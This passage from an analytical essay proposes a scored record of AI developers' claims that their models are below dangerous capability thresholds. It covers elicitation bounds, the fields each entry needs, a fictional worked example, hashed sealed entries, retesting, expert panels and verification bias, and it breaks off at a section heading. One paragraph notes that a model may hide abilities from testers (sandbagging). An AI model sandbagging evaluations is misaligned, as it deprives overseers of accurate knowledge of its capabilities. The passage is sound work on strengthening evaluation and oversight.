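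Let *C* be the model's ability under the best elicitation an attacker could realistically manage, and let *T* be the threshold. The upper bound *U* is the value for which

P(*C* ≤ *U*) = 0.95.

If *U* is at or above *T*, there is at least a 5% chance that the model has reached the threshold, so Hobbhahn's rule means acting whenever that chance is 5% or more. The comparison of misses and false alarms for precautionary calls gave the same cut-off when a miss was 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who considers a miss worse than that should use a higher bound.

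Hobbhahn proposes that evaluators predict the range by recording how much money, staff time and computing power they used on elicitation, then estimating what ten, a hundred or a thousand times as much could achieve, allowing for better techniques. For example, they might estimate what a determined actor with $1 million could get out of the model in four years' time. He also wants evaluators to learn how wrong their past predictions were and correct for it, which a scored record would let them do systematically. They could check some predictions quickly by using ten times the original resources and comparing the result with the forecast, but they would have to wait four years to check others.

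The rule is useful only if gains from elicitation are fairly regular. The range can be narrow if new techniques usually add a little, but if one occasionally multiplies a model's performance tenfold, an accurate range would be so wide that its upper end crossed nearly every threshold, and developers would have to treat almost every model as dangerous.

The available data may be too poor to show which is the case. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence behind AI forecasts, began as an attempt to forecast capability milestones. Its author found that few records connected a system's abilities with the resources used to build it. New versions of benchmarks didn't always keep the same scale, evaluators changed their methods, and many of the repeated measurements came from a few sources. When forecasters fit a trend to such data, the true figure may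 fall outside their 95% bound much more than 5% of the time.

Those changes also make it harder to grade old forecasts. Google DeepMind's 2024 paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* included estimates from professional forecasters of when AI systems would pass its tests. These were forecasts about future models, not determinations about an existing one. Grading them fairly requires later scores on the same tests, run in the same way.

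### Stating assumptions and publishing evidence

Other researchers have focused on the argument behind a determination. Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers should declare and justify the assumptions their evaluations rely on. They identify two that safety cases often depend on. One is that if a model doesn't show an ability in tests, it probably can't cause harm with it. The other is that evaluators will see weaker forms of a dangerous ability before the full ability appears.

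If a developer declared its assumptions, readers could tell which one had failed when a determination proved wrong, whereas a score alone would show only that the developer was wrong. If a new scaffold revealed an ability that the original testers had overlooked, the assumption about tests would have failed. If the ability appeared in a new model with no earlier signs, the assumption about warning signs would have failed.

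Declaring assumptions can also expose overconfidence. Suppose a developer judges that a model is below a threshold based on four independent assumptions, and is 95% sure of each. The chance that all four hold is about 81%. The model could still be below the threshold if one failed, but the developer would need some other reason to be 95% sure of the conclusion. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal encourages developers to reason this way, but it doesn't produce a probability that someone can later score.

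*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, require a "claim inventory" from any paper asserting that a powerful model is safe enough or below a threshold. The researchers submitting the paper would state the scope of each claim, the evidence needed to evaluate it, and any uncertainty from elicitation, limited access or later changes to the model. The inventory wouldn't include a probability or a later ruling on whether the claim was correct.

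Vishwarupe and colleagues would also limit how a paper can use a claim whose evidence is secret. If publishing the evidence would be dangerous, confidential reviewers could examine it. If the reviewers could not see it either, the claim could stay in the paper as context but could not support a conclusion such as "below threshold". Developers could adopt the same rule for their own determinations, most of which appear in company reports that a conference can't regulate.

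Reproducing a result doesn't show that it is accurate, because an independent team could rerun a weak evaluation and get the same misleadingly low score. The inventory would help a later scorer by preserving exactly what was claimed and on what evidence, but someone would still need to elicit the model's capabilities better to find out whether the claim was true.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks verification is premature given the available evidence. Writing in September about the risk of humanity losing control of AI, she considers companies' claims about this risk too general and imprecise to verify or disprove. There are also no settled methods for measuring it. She thinks the field most needs far more concrete evidence, both from the companies and from outside investigators who form and test hypotheses.

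Cotra wants investigators to publish as much of this evidence as they can. Readers would have to trust the investigators not to lie, but could form their own view of the difficult judgments. She expects three benefits. Companies could learn from each other's methods, which they struggle to share privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists with no stake in the companies' success could take part in setting standards. Outsiders could tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies that engaged them. She acknowledges limits, citing METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face incident, for which METR described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code.

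Her objection fully applies to vague claims, because a score for a claim that nobody can disprove is meaningless. It is less convincing as a reason to delay recording probabilities. Evaluators can gather better evidence later, provided the threshold's wording stays fixed, but a developer can't honestly supply last year's probability after learning the answer. Capability determinations are also narrower than claims about the overall risk of losing control.

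Readers can examine a published argument now, whereas scoring takes years to produce enough results. But a persuasive argument can lead to a wrong conclusion, and a record of results would reveal errors that careful readers had missed. Readers can also agree with a conclusion while finding the published evidence for it inadequate, as METR did with Anthropic's February verdict on AI research.

### Registries and regulatory filings

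Governments could keep these records. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, proposed that national governments require developers to register their most powerful models before release. Each entry would list the model's size, training data, computing power and security measures, along with the results of any evaluations the developer ran. They would not require particular evaluations, because they considered evaluation methods too immature.

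In this register, developers would list their models and report test scores, but they would not have to state whether a model had reached a dangerous threshold, how confident they were in that judgment, or what would prove it wrong. Compulsory registration would still be valuable because it gives a complete list. If developers chose which determinations to submit, they could leave out the doubtful ones, and nobody could calculate a reliable base rate of misses.

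Two features of the proposal would have to change for it to support a scored record. Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year and could keep information on only the most capable models in each family, but a scored record has to preserve every original entry, including those for models that have since been replaced. McKernon and colleagues also favour keeping the registry largely confidential, which would let a regulator, but not the public, compare developers' accuracy.

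The registries identified in 2024 had other purposes. New York City listed algorithmic tools used by its own agencies. China required providers of certain algorithms, including ones that could influence public opinion, to submit basic details and a self-assessment. The European Union's register of high-risk AI systems served mainly as a contact directory.

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a working system of checkable determinations. A company that signs must give the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model by the time the model goes on the market, although the Office may allow a short delay. The company must explain why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold". If one of those conditions occurs, it must update the report. For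 its most capable models, it generally must send an update at least every six months, with a log of what changed and why.

Requiring a company to name those conditions in advance makes its claim largely refutable. None of the five rulings from 2026 examined earlier was fully refutable. But the justification concerns acceptable risk, so a scorer would first have to separate out the claim about capability.

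The Code also has companies estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies. Somebody could score these estimates, but each company assesses when its own model has crossed the tier. If a company was slow to recognise the crossing, a forecast that was too late could look accurate. The estimates are also about future models, so they don't give the probability that today's model is below the tier.

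Regulators may get better evidence for checking past determinations. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office met signatories in July 2026 and discussed how information on real-world use of models could complement pre-release tests. If users got a model to do something its developer had judged it unable to do, that would be direct evidence that the determination was wrong.

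Public scorecards already exist for broader AI forecasts. State of AI Report's *Predictions* page lists 78 forecasts by the report's publishers, who have graded 69 of them: 33 hits, 13 partly right and 23 misses. Without probabilities, we can infer little about their calibration from the strict success rate of 48%. That rate would be about right if they had given each prediction a 50% chance, but terrible if they had been 90% sure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* similarly reviews a survey of predictions for that year. Both cover general AI progress, not developers' judgments about whether their own models have become dangerous.

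## What must each entry state?

Each entry must state enough for a stranger to tell, years later, whether the determination was right without asking the people who made it what they meant. Each entry therefore needs nine fields: the exact model and its safeguards, the threshold's wording on the date of the determination, the test result used as a proxy for the threshold, the elicitation the claim covers, a deadline, a probability, the evidence and any dissent, the criteria for resolution, and the names of those who signed.

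The closest existing template is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it with advice from 23 experts. Its 28 criteria include reporting the model version, the safeguards active during testing, the elicitation methods, disagreements over the results and the conditions that would falsify the conclusion. None requires the probability that the conclusion is right, a date for checking it or a signature. The criteria measure only how fully a developer reports an evaluation, so a badly flawed evaluation can get full marks.

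### The model, the threshold and the test

In each entry, the developer should name the exact version it judged, and it should keep a copy of that version for retesting. If the entry gives only a product name, the developer can excuse a determination that later looks wrong by saying it had judged a different version.

The safeguards matter because a model that refuses dangerous questions scores badly on them even if it could answer them correctly. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to list the active safeguards and describe how hard testers tried to get round them. They also note that removing safeguards by further training can lower a model's performance, so testing only that version may also miss some capabilities. For an inability argument, the entry has to cover the model with its safeguards removed.

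Each entry should state the threshold in full, with its definitions, because developers revise their frameworks, as Anthropic did with its threshold for novel weapons. A word can also change meaning within one document. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, warn that "uplift" may have a stricter meaning in a safety argument's main claims than in its supporting claims. McCaslin and colleagues' sample text avoids this kind of vagueness by describing a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree that is trying to make an agent on an official list of the most dangerous ones.

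The entry must also state a test result that everyone has agreed will count as reaching the threshold. Otherwise the developer can respond to each success by calling the test too easy. In another of McCaslin and colleagues' samples, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test would be strong evidence against the capability, while a higher score would be only minor evidence for it. That cutoff can support a below-threshold call but can't show that one was wrong, so the entry would also need a harder result to mark the threshold.

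### Whose elicitation?

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the effect of elicitation with an invented model that averages 47.3% under standard conditions. Extra scaffolding raises this to 52.6%, and more computing time with the best of five answers raises it to 63.7%. If a score below 60% ruled out the capability, the developer's conclusion would depend on how much elicitation it had done. A claim that a model cannot do X is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who is trying, with what, and by when.

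Let *E*(*a*, *t*) be all the methods that an attacker *a* could use by date *t*, and let *s*(*e*) be the model's success rate under method *e*, as before. A below-threshold call asserts that

max *s*(*e*) < *T*, taken over every *e* in *E*(*a*, *t*),

where *T* is the success rate that counts as reaching the threshold. A better-funded attacker or a later date can add methods to the set but can't remove any, so the chance that the call is wrong can only stay the same or rise. A developer might honestly put a 1% chance on being wrong that a model "cannot do X today with our tools" and 15% on being wrong that it "cannot do X within a year for a well-funded team". Anyone who gives both claims the same probability is assuming that the extra money and time will make no difference.

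Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* offers a way to choose who should attack the model in a test. Developers can't test a model on the criminals they fear, so they use a "bounding adversary", a team at least as dangerous as those criminals. If that team can't get the model to do the harm, weaker attackers shouldn't be able to either. The essay's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors, hired to test the system by attacking it. They would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists likely to try and be more skilled than each of them. This preserves part of the inability argument, because the testers' best result can serve as an upper bound on what a weaker group could get.

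The comparison is between the labour and skill on each side, so the entry has to state both, along with budget, tools and access. This comparison fails for some attackers. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could produce a bounding adversary for "the entirety of the ML research community", and its essay suggests forecasting how methods will improve and repeating the tests as they do. That works while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can restrict it after a bad result. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or thieves have taken them, it can't recall them. An entry that omits access to the weights could describe either situation.

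Developers tend to be vague about the attackers they have in mind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 75% for saying that testers should extrapolate their results to the resources of the relevant attackers, but asked what those resources were. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that readers cannot reliably interpret an evaluation that does not specify its attacker, or compare two evaluations without a common way of describing attackers. A developer that made claims only about lone novices would also face easier questions than one that made claims about state laboratories.

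A red team can't stand in for the model itself, which might hide an ability from its testers. Redwood Research treats this hiding, known as sandbagging, as a separate problem that requires evidence either that the model isn't doing it or that training has removed the behaviour. If the claim covers a model acting on its own, the entry should say so, and an ability the model concealed should count as a miss because the model had it.

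The deadline limits how far elicitation can improve before someone checks the claim. Without one, a developer can dismiss a later success by saying it used methods that did not exist when the developer made its determination. A critic could also wait ten years for a technique that makes almost any old determination look wrong. Developers could give more than one date, for example a 2% chance that somebody will show within three months that the model has reached the threshold, and a 5% chance that somebody will show it within a year.

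### A number instead of "very low"

Readers disagree widely about what probability words mean. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people statements from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. They compared the answers with the official US standard, in which "very unlikely" means 5–20%. When readers saw only the words, their ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. Adding the numbers in brackets after the words raised the overlap to 66%. A link to a table of definitions raised it only to 39%, partly because fewer than half the readers opened the table. A developer that defines "low" in an appendix should therefore expect most readers to miss it.

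Low probabilities are especially hard to convey in words. Wintle and colleagues found that people's best estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Below-threshold calls depend on these low-probability phrases. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), which pools earlier studies of human readers, puts "very unlikely" at about 12% and "very low chance" at 14%, although the second figure comes from only 27 responses. A developer that writes "very low" to mean 1% expects one miss in a hundred such calls, while a reader who takes it to mean 14% expects fourteen.

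"Cannot rule out" means only "possible", and readers disagree even more about that word. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that "possible" has the widest spread of interpretations of any common probability expression, with some people placing it near zero and others near 50%.

Many experts prefer words because a figure such as 5% looks like the result of a calculation. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that faced this objection when it began adding numbers to its forecasts. Over eight years its members got used to the numbers, which drew more attention to the judgments. A developer that still finds a single figure too precise can give a range, such as 2–10%. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* suggests dropping the words and cites an experiment with 1,202 people in which readers understood numerical ranges significantly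 better than words alone. But the entry must state in advance which number in the range will be scored. Otherwise, the developer could later choose the end that scores better. "Below 5%" has the same problem because it covers both 4% and one in a million. The problem was extreme in the staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, whose lowest answer was "<50%".

### Evidence, doubts and a signature

Each entry needs to give the reasons for its number. Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases, offers a way to organise them. The people making the case first argue that the system is safe. They and outside challengers then look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step from the evidence to the claim. Finally, they decide whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. The original proposal, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), keeps the defeaters and the answers to them in the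 case as part of the record.

The method can also turn confidence in the parts of an argument into confidence in its conclusion. One version multiplies the probabilities of the supporting claims, as in the earlier example of four assumptions held at 95% each. With *n* claims held at probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, a more cautious version adds up the doubts and subtracts them from one:

1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) + … + (1 − *pₙ*)].

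Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on a small piece of a safety case about hacking. They gave its seven parts illustrative probabilities between 60% and 90%. Multiplying these gave about 17%, and the cautious method gave a number below zero, which they treated as zero. To reach 95% by either method, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every part, and a complete safety case has many more than seven parts.

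A developer shouldn't copy such a figure into an entry, because it measures only how well the argument holds. More thorough arguments also score lower, because each additional claim reduces the total. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method, attach little significance to the absolute values and recommend using them for comparisons. Practitioners are even more sceptical. Of 19 interviewed in a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

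The comparisons are still useful. In the hacking example, answering the doubt that new kinds of attack go unnoticed for weeks would raise the total from 17% to 25%. Answering the doubt that managers would delay a shutdown would raise it only to 20%, so the developer should investigate the doubt about unnoticed attacks first. The entry should give the judge's own overall estimate as the probability and list the main doubts beside it.

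Each entry should also record dissent, preferably as each reviewer's own probability. If a company publishes 5% and one reviewer said 30%, later readers can find out which of them tends to be right. If OpenAI's leadership overrules its Safety Advisory Group, for instance, the entry should include both probabilities. It should also name those who signed, so that readers know whose record a miss belongs to. Assurance 2.0 has a form for this, the "sentencing statement", in which an evaluator declares in the first person that the case is sound, that he or she has explored the doubts, and what evidence could disprove it.

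### A full entry and two that escape

Suppose a fictional company, Tarn Labs, judges that its model Larch 2 is below a threshold for hacking and estimates a 5% chance that this judgment is wrong.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | Larch 2, version 2.0.4, with refusals and filters removed; Tarn keeps a copy until the entry is resolved |
| Threshold on December 1, 2026 | "Can break into a well-defended company network without human help", with all definitions attached |
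| Result that stands for it | Full control of at least 5 of 10 unseen practice networks, with up to 10 attempts at each |
| Elicitation covered | Up to five experienced AI engineers spending up to $500,000, computing included; any public tool; further training on Tarn's servers; no copy of the weights |
| Deadline | December 1, 2027, including methods invented by then |
| Probability | 5% that the model has reached the threshold |
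| Evidence and dissent | Tarn's testers spent $40,000 and the model took over 1 network of 10; one of four reviewers gave 15%, because scores were still rising when testing stopped |
| Resolution | *Reached* if any team within these limits gets the result and an independent panel confirms it; *not reached* if an independent team spends at least $400,000 and no team succeeds; *void* if nobody makes such an attempt |
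| Signed | Head of evaluations and chief executive, both at 5% |

The "void" rule prevents Tarn from getting credit for a model that nobody retested. The budget protects Tarn too, because a result from a team that spent $2 million would not show whether this entry was right.

Suppose that in August 2027 an outside team spends $300,000 and gets Larch 2 to take control of seven of the ten networks. Once the panel confirms the result, the entry goes on Tarn's record as a miss.

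Tarn could have written instead, "Larch 2 does not currently have meaningful autonomous hacking ability, and we consider the risk very low." With this wording, no result could force Tarn to concede that it was wrong. After the August result, it could reply that success on practice networks is not "meaningful" ability, that "currently" referred to December, and that the risk was very low because of its safeguards.

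A more careful version is "We put the chance that Larch 2 can take over 5 of 10 practice networks under our elicitation at 5%." This includes a number and a test, but the outside team's success doesn't count against it because that team used its own elicitation. Only Tarn could run a test that proves the claim wrong, and without a deadline it never has to. Abaluck's template for forecasts of harm, which requires a fixed condition, outcome and deadline, would catch the missing date but would still let the claim exclude outside attackers.

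### Sealed entries

Some entries would contain details that help attackers, such as which steps towards a weapon the model can already perform. A developer can keep such an entry private and still prove that it existed on a certain date by publishing its cryptographic hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from the text. Changing even one comma changes the string, and nobody can feasibly work out the text from the string or find a different text that produces the same one. When the developer later publishes the entry, anyone can recompute the hash and check that nothing has changed.

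Anthropic (2026) already does this for security flaws that its models find in open-source software. On November 2, its public ledger held 7,349 hashes. Before the company tells a program's maintainers about a flaw, the ledger shows only a hash and a date, and the details follow once the disclosure period ends. Withdrawn entries stay in the list, marked as withdrawn. A record of determinations should copy that rule, or developers could quietly delete their worst calls. It should date each forecast from the day an outsider could first see the hash, rather than copy Anthropic's "date committed", which comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash was computed or first listed.

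An outsider may be able to work out a short entry from its hash. If the only secret in Tarn's entry were a whole-number percentage, an outsider could hash every possible version and see which one matched. To prevent this, Tarn would also have to add a long random string to the text before hashing it, and reveal that string when it opened the entry.

A custodian, such as a government AI security institute, could hold the full text of each sealed entry, confirm that it has all nine fields and release it on a fixed date. A hash can't show that an entry is complete or make a developer open an embarrassing one. McCaslin and colleagues similarly recommend that developers give dangerous test details to an independent body, which would vouch for them in the public report. The developer should still publish the hash, because the custodian might lose the text or come under pressure to alter it. Most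 entries would need little sealing. Tarn could publish the model's name, the threshold, the deadline and the 5% on the first day, and withhold only the evidence that would help an attacker.

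## How can an entry be resolved later?

The most reliable way to resolve an entry is to retest the same model by a fixed date, with more effort and better methods than the original testers used. Other evidence can show that a model had reached the threshold, but rarely that it had not.

| Source of a ruling | Can it establish "reached"? | Can it establish "not reached"? | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
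| Retest of the same model with better elicitation | Yes | Yes, if the testers try hard enough | Testers still overlook the ability |
| Independent evaluator's second judgment on the original evidence | No | No | The evaluator can't see what the first tests missed |
| Experience from wide use | Yes, if others can reproduce it | Rarely | Nobody tried, or nobody noticed |
| Documented misuse incident | Yes, if investigators can show what the model did | No | The attackers did the difficult part themselves |
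| Developer's own correction | Yes | No | The developer speaks up late or not at all |

### Retesting the model

A retest checks the entry's exact claim, that nobody working within stated limits can get the model to do the task. Outsiders can run a retest even on an unreleased model if the company gives them access. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report.

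Retesters can still get the wrong answer. If they try no harder than the first testers, they will probably overlook the same abilities, so the entry by the fictional Tarn Labs required a team to spend at least $400,000 before its failure counted as "not reached". A model can also pass a retest by luck. If a model below the threshold has a 5% chance of passing each retest and ten teams try, the chance of at least one pass is about 40%. A success should therefore count only if the model repeats it on new tasks.

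Rerunning the original test first helps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) argues that published scores mix what a model can do with what its scaffold lets it do, and separates the two by running five models with three scaffolds on the same questions. If a retest with the old scaffold reproduces the old score and a new scaffold raises it, better elicitation probably explains the difference. If the old scaffold gives a very different score, something else has probably changed, such as the tasks, the grading or the model itself.

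Even a careful retest may be too imprecise to settle a close call. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes about half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a developer had set a threshold at 24 hours, nobody could have told from that result whether the model had crossed it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

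### Second opinions and corrections

An independent evaluator can reread the original evidence, which takes much less work than rerunning the tests but checks only the argument, not the model. Such a review would probably have rejected Anthropic's February verdict on AI research, though METR (2026) accepted that verdict on later evidence. A reviewer could also uphold a wrong verdict, because if the first testers overlooked an ability, someone who sees only their results may well overlook it too.

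A second judgment should go into the record as a separate entry with its own probability. It should not resolve the first entry, and both should stay unchanged. METR published an original and an updated version of its February review and recommends that readers use the original, which assesses the report as METR received it.

A developer's own correction can resolve an entry if it counts against the developer, because a company has little reason to lie when it says its model had reached the threshold after all. A company that says its below-threshold call has held up is only repeating its own judgment, so that statement can't resolve the entry. A statement that the company can no longer rule the threshold out doesn't count as a correction.

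### Public use and incidents

A quiet year after release is weak evidence that a model is below a threshold. For the public to learn of an incident, somebody has to attempt the harm, get past the safeguards, and do something that others notice and trace to the model. Suppose that for a model above the threshold the chances of these steps are 20%, 25% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The chance of a visible incident within the year is then

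0.20 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 2.5%.

A judge who gave the model a 5% chance of having reached the threshold should lower that to only 4.9% after a year without incident. If the model instead failed a retest that detects the ability 80% of the time, the chance would fall to about 1%.

Medical researchers have also treated a lack of trouble as a test result. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had angiography, the more reliable test. For the other 74, the researchers counted a lack of evidence of embolism during follow-up as a negative result. They could therefore have missed clots that caused no noticeable problems.

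Public use is better evidence when people have harmless reasons to attempt the task and talk about it. METR could reasonably give weight to the lack of reports of Opus 4.6 automating research, because many companies would want to do that and some would announce it. A lack of reports is weaker evidence that a model can't help make a weapon, because somebody who used it that way would keep quiet.

An incident can make a model seem to have met a threshold when it hasn't. For example, OpenAI's High threshold concerns help to novices, so a trained biologist's use of a model in an attack doesn't show that the model meets it. An incident should resolve an entry only if investigators can identify the version of the model, reconstruct what it did and show that this met the entry's criteria. They may need detailed logs to do this. When METR investigated the hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging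 Face, it examined how the AI agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated. If investigators can't establish all this, the incident should trigger a quick retest.

This is also why the ruling should be about capability, not harm. Two companies might both judge equally capable models to be below the threshold, but only one might have safeguards that work. A ruling based on harm could mark that company's judgment right and the other's wrong. The company with working safeguards would have no reason to doubt its judgment until those safeguards failed.

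### Rules for hard cases

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has two ways to close a disputed question without scoring it. It resolves the question as "ambiguous" when nobody can tell what happened, and "annuls" it when the facts are clear but the question's wording doesn't cover them.

A record of determinations should void an entry if its wording turns out to be unclear. If the wording is clear but the facts are still uncertain after a proper retest, the entry should be resolved as a probability. For example, a ruling that there was a 60% chance the model had reached the threshold would count as 0.6 of a miss. Models near a threshold will often be hard to place, and voiding those entries would remove the hardest calls from every judge's record. Users of the prediction market Manifold discuss the same compromise in *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*.

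An elicitation method invented after the call should count if somebody uses it before the deadline and within the entry's limits. An entry that excluded all new methods would be little more than what *Frontier Lag* (2026) calls a claim about a "testing configuration". If the method appears after the deadline, the record keeper should note it beside the entry but not change the ruling.

New tools may also include newer AI models. Suppose Tarn's model, Larch 2, takes over seven practice networks with the help of a much stronger model released in 2027. The stronger model may have done all the work, so the retesters should repeat the attempt without Larch 2. If the stronger model does about as well alone, the success should not count.

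If a developer has retired a model but kept a copy, the copy can still be retested. A later version with different weights can't be used instead, because further training may have added or removed the ability. If no copy exists and no earlier evidence settles the question, the entry is void. So that developers don't gain from deleting models, the record should list every void entry with the reason, and count each one as a possible miss when reporting the range of a developer's error rate.

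When a developer rewrites a threshold, the old wording still applies to the old entry, and the developer makes a new entry under the new wording. Disputes also arise over unchanged wording. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) reports a dispute on the prediction market Polymarket over whether an interim agreement met a contract's requirement of "permanent" peace. If an entry has two reasonable readings, the people resolving it should rule under each. The entry stands if the two rulings agree and is void if they differ.

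Developers might object that an entry is ambiguous only when it is about to resolve against them. Metaculus requires stronger evidence from people who first complain about a question's wording after it has closed, and the record should have the same rule. People can sometimes foresee that a question will be ambiguous. In 2022, Metaculus ran a separate question on whether its question about Russian troops in Kyiv would resolve as ambiguous, and the answer was yes.

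Each ruling should remain provisional for a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, while others check it. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* describes avoidable disputes that began when people proposed a result based on early data, such as motor-racing results that officials could still change. After that period, a ruling should change only if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time, for example because the retesters had used the wrong version of the model.

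### When evaluators disagree

If a retest clearly meets the entry's criteria, the keeper of the record can apply them without calling a panel. *Diagnostic accuracy of evaluation of suspected syncope in the emergency department*, a study of fainting, similarly accepted a diagnosis when the treating doctor, a research doctor and a year of follow-up all pointed to it with high confidence, and sent every other case to three independent specialists.

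A panel is useful when a result is close to the threshold or evaluators disagree about what it means. In its assessment of Anthropic's rate of progress, METR reported that much of the confidential evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". A panel would probably have had to resolve that case by assigning a probability instead of a yes or no.

Medical researchers often use expert panels when no definitive test for a disease exists, but many describe them poorly. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen et al., 2013) reviewed 81 studies that used panels this way. Most panels of known size had two or three members. Only 36% of the studies reported how the panel handled disagreements, and 69% gave an incomplete account of how it made decisions, so readers can't tell whether the panel reached a considered judgment or followed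 its most forceful member.

Two medical studies used better designs. *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections* had three doctors label each patient without seeing one another's labels or the result of the blood test under study. The majority decided the label, and doctors could answer "indeterminate". *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of an ear disorder, used two panels and gave both the same 20 patients to see how often the panels agreed.

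A panel for the record could have three members and work as follows:

1. The members see the entry's criteria and the retest results, but not the developer's probability or its argument.
2. Each member writes down a probability that the model had reached the threshold, with reasons, before any discussion.
3. They meet, discuss their reasons and revise their estimates if they wish.
4. If all three agree that the evidence meets or fails the criteria, they rule "reached" or "not reached". Otherwise, the median of their probabilities becomes the ruling.
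5. The record publishes every estimate, including the first ones.

Hiding the developer's probability from the panel matters most when the panel's ruling is also a probability. A panel that had seen Tarn's 5% might settle on something near 5%, and Tarn's forecast would have helped determine its own grade. Medical researchers call this incorporation bias.

The entry should name the panel in advance. *types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell cultured meat by the end of 2021. The bettors eventually needed an arbiter to decide what the words meant. For its most important questions, Metaculus names a Resolution Council, a person or group with authority to decide the outcome, and can replace a member who is no longer available. Panel members must also have no stake in the result. In *Prediction markets are unreliable truth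 machines*, Vigna (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that people can manipulate how Polymarket decides outcomes.

### Rechecking only some of the calls

Retests take a lot of work, so most entries may never get one. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, whereas a capability retest could take a skilled team months. If nobody plans which models to retest, people will mostly retest the ones that have raised suspicion.

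Resolving entries only when someone exposes a miss would badly distort the record. Suppose 100 below-threshold calls each have an estimated 5% chance of being wrong, and five are wrong. If users or investigators expose those five and nobody retests the other 95, every resolved entry is a miss, even though the 5% estimate was accurate. Metaculus warns about questions like this, which have no clear way to resolve as "no" and can realistically only resolve as "yes" or be annulled.

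Statisticians call the problem verification bias, or partial verification bias. It arises when researchers check only some test results against a better test, and those results are not typical of the rest. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 medical studies that found it in 54% of them.

Suppose a fictional evaluator, Heron Evaluations, has made 20 below-threshold calls on different models and gave each a 5% chance of being wrong. Other teams have retested eight of the models and found that two of the calls were misses. The miss rate among the retested calls is 25%, five times what Heron stated. The other 12 calls have not been checked, so Heron's true miss rate could be anywhere from 10% (2 in 20, if all 12 were right) to 70% (14 in 20, if all 12 were wrong).

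In general, if an evaluator has made *n* calls, others have retested *m* of them and *k* were misses, the true miss rate lies between

*k*/*n* and (*k* + *n* − *m*)/*n*.

The width of this range is the share of calls that nobody has retested, here 60%. Where the true miss rate falls within the range depends on why people chose those eight models to retest. The 25% figure is probably too high if they chose models that seemed suspiciously capable, and probably too low if developers offered only models they were sure about. At the lower end of the range, the misses would not be enough to fault Heron, because an evaluator whose 5% was justified would still have two or more misses in 20 independent calls about 26% of the time.

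Researchers sometimes try to correct for the bias afterwards. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds 50 cancers. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds five. The scan therefore detected 50 of the 55 cancers confirmed by biopsy, or 91%. But if the people who had a biopsy are typical of everyone with the same scan result, the scan detected about 67 cancers and missed about 50, so its true detection rate is only 57%.

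The correction is unreliable when researchers have found few misses. With two missed cancers instead of five among the 40, the corrected rate would be 77%; with one, it would be 87%. One patient out of 500 would therefore change the estimate by ten percentage points, and a record of AI determinations would have far fewer cases.

The usual corrections also assume that, among people with the same test result and other recorded facts, those who are checked are as likely to have the disease as those who aren't. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) offers newer methods that still depend on this assumption. It would be hard to defend for AI models, because people would choose which ones to retest partly based on rumours, private access and developers' willingness to cooperate.

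### Retesting a random sample

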